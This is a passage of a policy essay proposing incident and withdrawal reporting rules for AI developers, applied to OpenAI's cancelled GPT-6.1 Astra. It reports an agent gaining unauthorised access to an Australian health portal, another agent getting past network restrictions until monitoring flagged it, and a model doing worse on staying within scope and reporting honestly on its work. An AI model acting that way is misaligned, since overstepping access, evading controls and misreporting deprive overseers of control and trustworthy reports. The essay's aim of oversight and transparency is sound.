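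OpenAI's handling of a breach in Australia shows why a first notice should not wait for a full investigation. One of its agents gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026. OpenAI identified the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency*. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, accepted that OpenAI should have been much faster. He said some governments want a deep analysis before they hear about an incident, while others want to know immediately. A short notice followed by a full report would satisfy both.

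Lehane said that OpenAI alerts an affected organisation once it is confident it has identified an incident, and The Straits Times reports that he did not commit to a deadline. As with car defects, this lets the company decide when the reporting period starts. Under the proposal, the period starts with a recorded event, such as a cancelled launch or a second failed test. If the failure turns out to have been caused by a faulty test, the developer can file a correction.

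The regulator could postpone the public notice by up to 90 days if attackers could exploit the fault in a model that is still in use. Customers who need to protect themselves should still get a warning, even if it contains no technical detail. Developers should also be able to send one form to every authority. Sidhu and colleagues call for more research on aligning reporting duties across jurisdictions. Unless those duties are aligned, a large developer could end up describing one failure in several incompatible ways.

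### Objections to publishing

Details of a failed hacking or biology test could help an attacker. The public version should therefore omit working exploits, jailbreak prompts and biological methods, and state only the type and severity of the danger. It should also omit the test cases, so that they stay usable for later models. Honesty failures rarely involve dangerous details, so safety is a poor reason to leave out how often a model misreported its work. Even announcing that a model has a dangerous ability shows thieves which weights are worth stealing, so the regulator should be able to keep the ability confidential until it is satisfied with the developer's security.

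The shared-base field need not expose trade secrets. A label such as "base model 7" can show that two products are related without disclosing how the company trained either of them. Developers already routinely publish much of the other information for released models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on training data, internal deployment, named tests of deception, and outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. It would be odd for OpenAI to treat the same categories as secret for a model it decided not to sell. Developers have a stronger case for secrecy about abilities that rivals do not yet know about, and they should be able to mark those entries as withheld.

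Investors may sue if a report drives down the value of their shares. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25tn, so even a 1% fall would mean a loss of $12.5bn. But to win, investors usually have to show that the company misled them, and a prompt, dated account makes that harder. Forecasts are riskier, which is why the form covers conditions for return and not a return date. Between the notice to the regulator and the notice to the public, staff and officials would also have information that investors did not, so the company should bar them from trading its shares.

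A developer that explains why it withdrew a model may end up worse off than one that stays silent. OpenAI explained why it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and got headlines about deception. Google gave no clear reason for shelving Gemini 3.5 Pro, which left its critics with less to quote. Candour does earn some credit. In his review of the GPT-6.2 system card, thezvi praised OpenAI for plainly reporting that the models had become easier to jailbreak and that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached OpenAI's "High" level for AI self-improvement. But much of what he read also alarmed him, and one newsletter writer's approval is unlikely to make up for lost customers.

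Making withdrawal reports compulsory reduces the disadvantage of publishing them, because rivals have to report too. Some disadvantage remains, since a developer with strict limits will fail its own tests more often than one with loose limits. Reports should therefore show the limit beside each result, and regulators should not rank developers by how many reports they publish. The rule must also require developers to test their models.

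A developer could relabel a safety withdrawal as a commercial decision. The proposed triggers make this less useful because they depend on events, not motives. If a candidate breached a limit and the developer then cancelled it, a report is due even if the developer says the model was too expensive to run. The developer can give both reasons. If a developer claims that a cancelled candidate passed every test, an executive should sign the claim and regulators should be able to inspect the test records. These rules would miss a developer that drops a model before running a test it expects the model to fail, so a developer that cancels a model after setting a launch date should at least have to list the tests it skipped.

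Sidhu and colleagues warn that wider reporting duties increase the burden on companies and authorities, particularly if officials review each report by hand. They also ask whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many. Keeping one continuing record for each combination of fault and base model would reduce the number of withdrawal reports and put the whole history in one place. The first page should be a summary that a customer can read in a few minutes. Researchers who want to compare hundreds of cases need the same data in a machine-readable file, which Sidhu and colleagues also recommend.

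### Protection for developers that report promptly

Aviation already rewards prompt reports. Pilots in the United States who unintentionally break a rule can generally avoid a fine or suspension if they report it to a NASA-run scheme within ten days, though the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A similar scheme for AI could waive the penalty for discovering a fault late if the developer then reports it on time, corrects mistakes and cooperates with investigators. It could also specify that a first notice is not an admission of liability. Victims should keep their right to sue, and developers should get no protection for making false statements or leaving a dangerous model in service.

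Leniency for developers that report honestly works only if staying silent would cost them more on average. Suppose an honest report costs a developer $20m in lost business and brings no fine. If the developer stays silent, it has a one in four chance of being exposed, which would cost the same $20m plus a fine. The average cost of silence is then $5m plus a quarter of the fine, so reporting is cheaper only if the fine exceeds $60m. California's maximum fine is $1m, so waiving it would make no difference to such a developer. If whistleblowers and embedded evaluators raised the chance of exposure to one in two, the fine would need to exceed only $20m.

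To protect employees, the public version should describe serious objections without naming the people who made them. In a small team, even a job title could identify someone. The regulator can hold the names and should be able to speak to those employees without their managers present.

### GPT-6.1 Astra on the proposed form

The entries below rest mainly on Saachi Jain's remarks to the Wall Street Journal. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* and Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* both repeat those remarks, so they do not independently confirm them. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that CNBC separately confirmed the decision.

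| Field | Public facts | Still empty |
|---|---|---|
| Model and family | GPT-6.1 Astra, successor to GPT-6 Astra | Checkpoint identifier |
| Action | Withheld | Date of the decision; whether work on this version continued |
| Evaluation and limit | Staying within scope; reporting honestly on its work | Names of the tests; limits; configuration tested |
| Result | Worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations | Failure rates; number of runs; uncertainty |
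| Attempts and repairs | Further reinforcement learning planned | Number of tests; earlier repairs; cause |
| Chronology | Launch planned for October 2026; cancellation confirmed on 28 September | First warning; first failed test |
| Decision and dissent | Jain explained the decision | Who decided; any objections |
| Remaining use | OpenAI kept the base model | Internal use of GPT-6.1 Astra; training on its outputs |
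| Shared base | OpenAI hoped to reuse the base for future GPT-6 models | Which released models use it; their results on the failed tests |
| Outside confirmation | None known | Whether any outsider tested the model |
| Conditions for return | OpenAI's "safety standards", in general terms | Test, limit and number of clean runs |

None of the 11 fields is complete. OpenAI must already have most of the missing facts, such as the date of the decision and the number of runs, so it could easily supply them. For the previous model, OpenAI published the 0% result on overstepping, and its safety overview describes a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the same tests would show roughly how much worse it was.

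The decision field is empty for a different reason, which is that OpenAI has not said publicly who made the trade-off for GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai quotes Jain as saying that safety and alignment always involve one. On 18 November OpenAI wrote that its safety determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee. That describes the usual procedure but doesn't show whether either body considered this model.

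A chronology would also keep readers from confusing this model with the agent that got past OpenAI's network restrictions on 20 September, a breach that led to the company's separate pause. Monitoring flagged that agent after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. Mint reports that OpenAI said the agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra, but a reader who saw only the two headlines could easily have connected them.

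The shared-base field matters most to customers, because OpenAI was selling two other models with the 6.1 number within a month. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers GPT-6.1 Terra more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. That is encouraging, but the comparison is with an older model, not with GPT-6.1 Astra or GPT-6 Astra. Because a shared version number does not prove a shared base, customers cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol shares the withheld model's base, or how either would do on the tests that model failed.

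If the proposed deadlines had run from 28 September, they would have required a notice to the regulator by 1 October, a public notice by 5 October and a full report by 28 October. GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale on 17 November, so customers would have had almost three weeks beforehand to read which tests its predecessor had failed and to ask OpenAI for the new model's results on the same tests.
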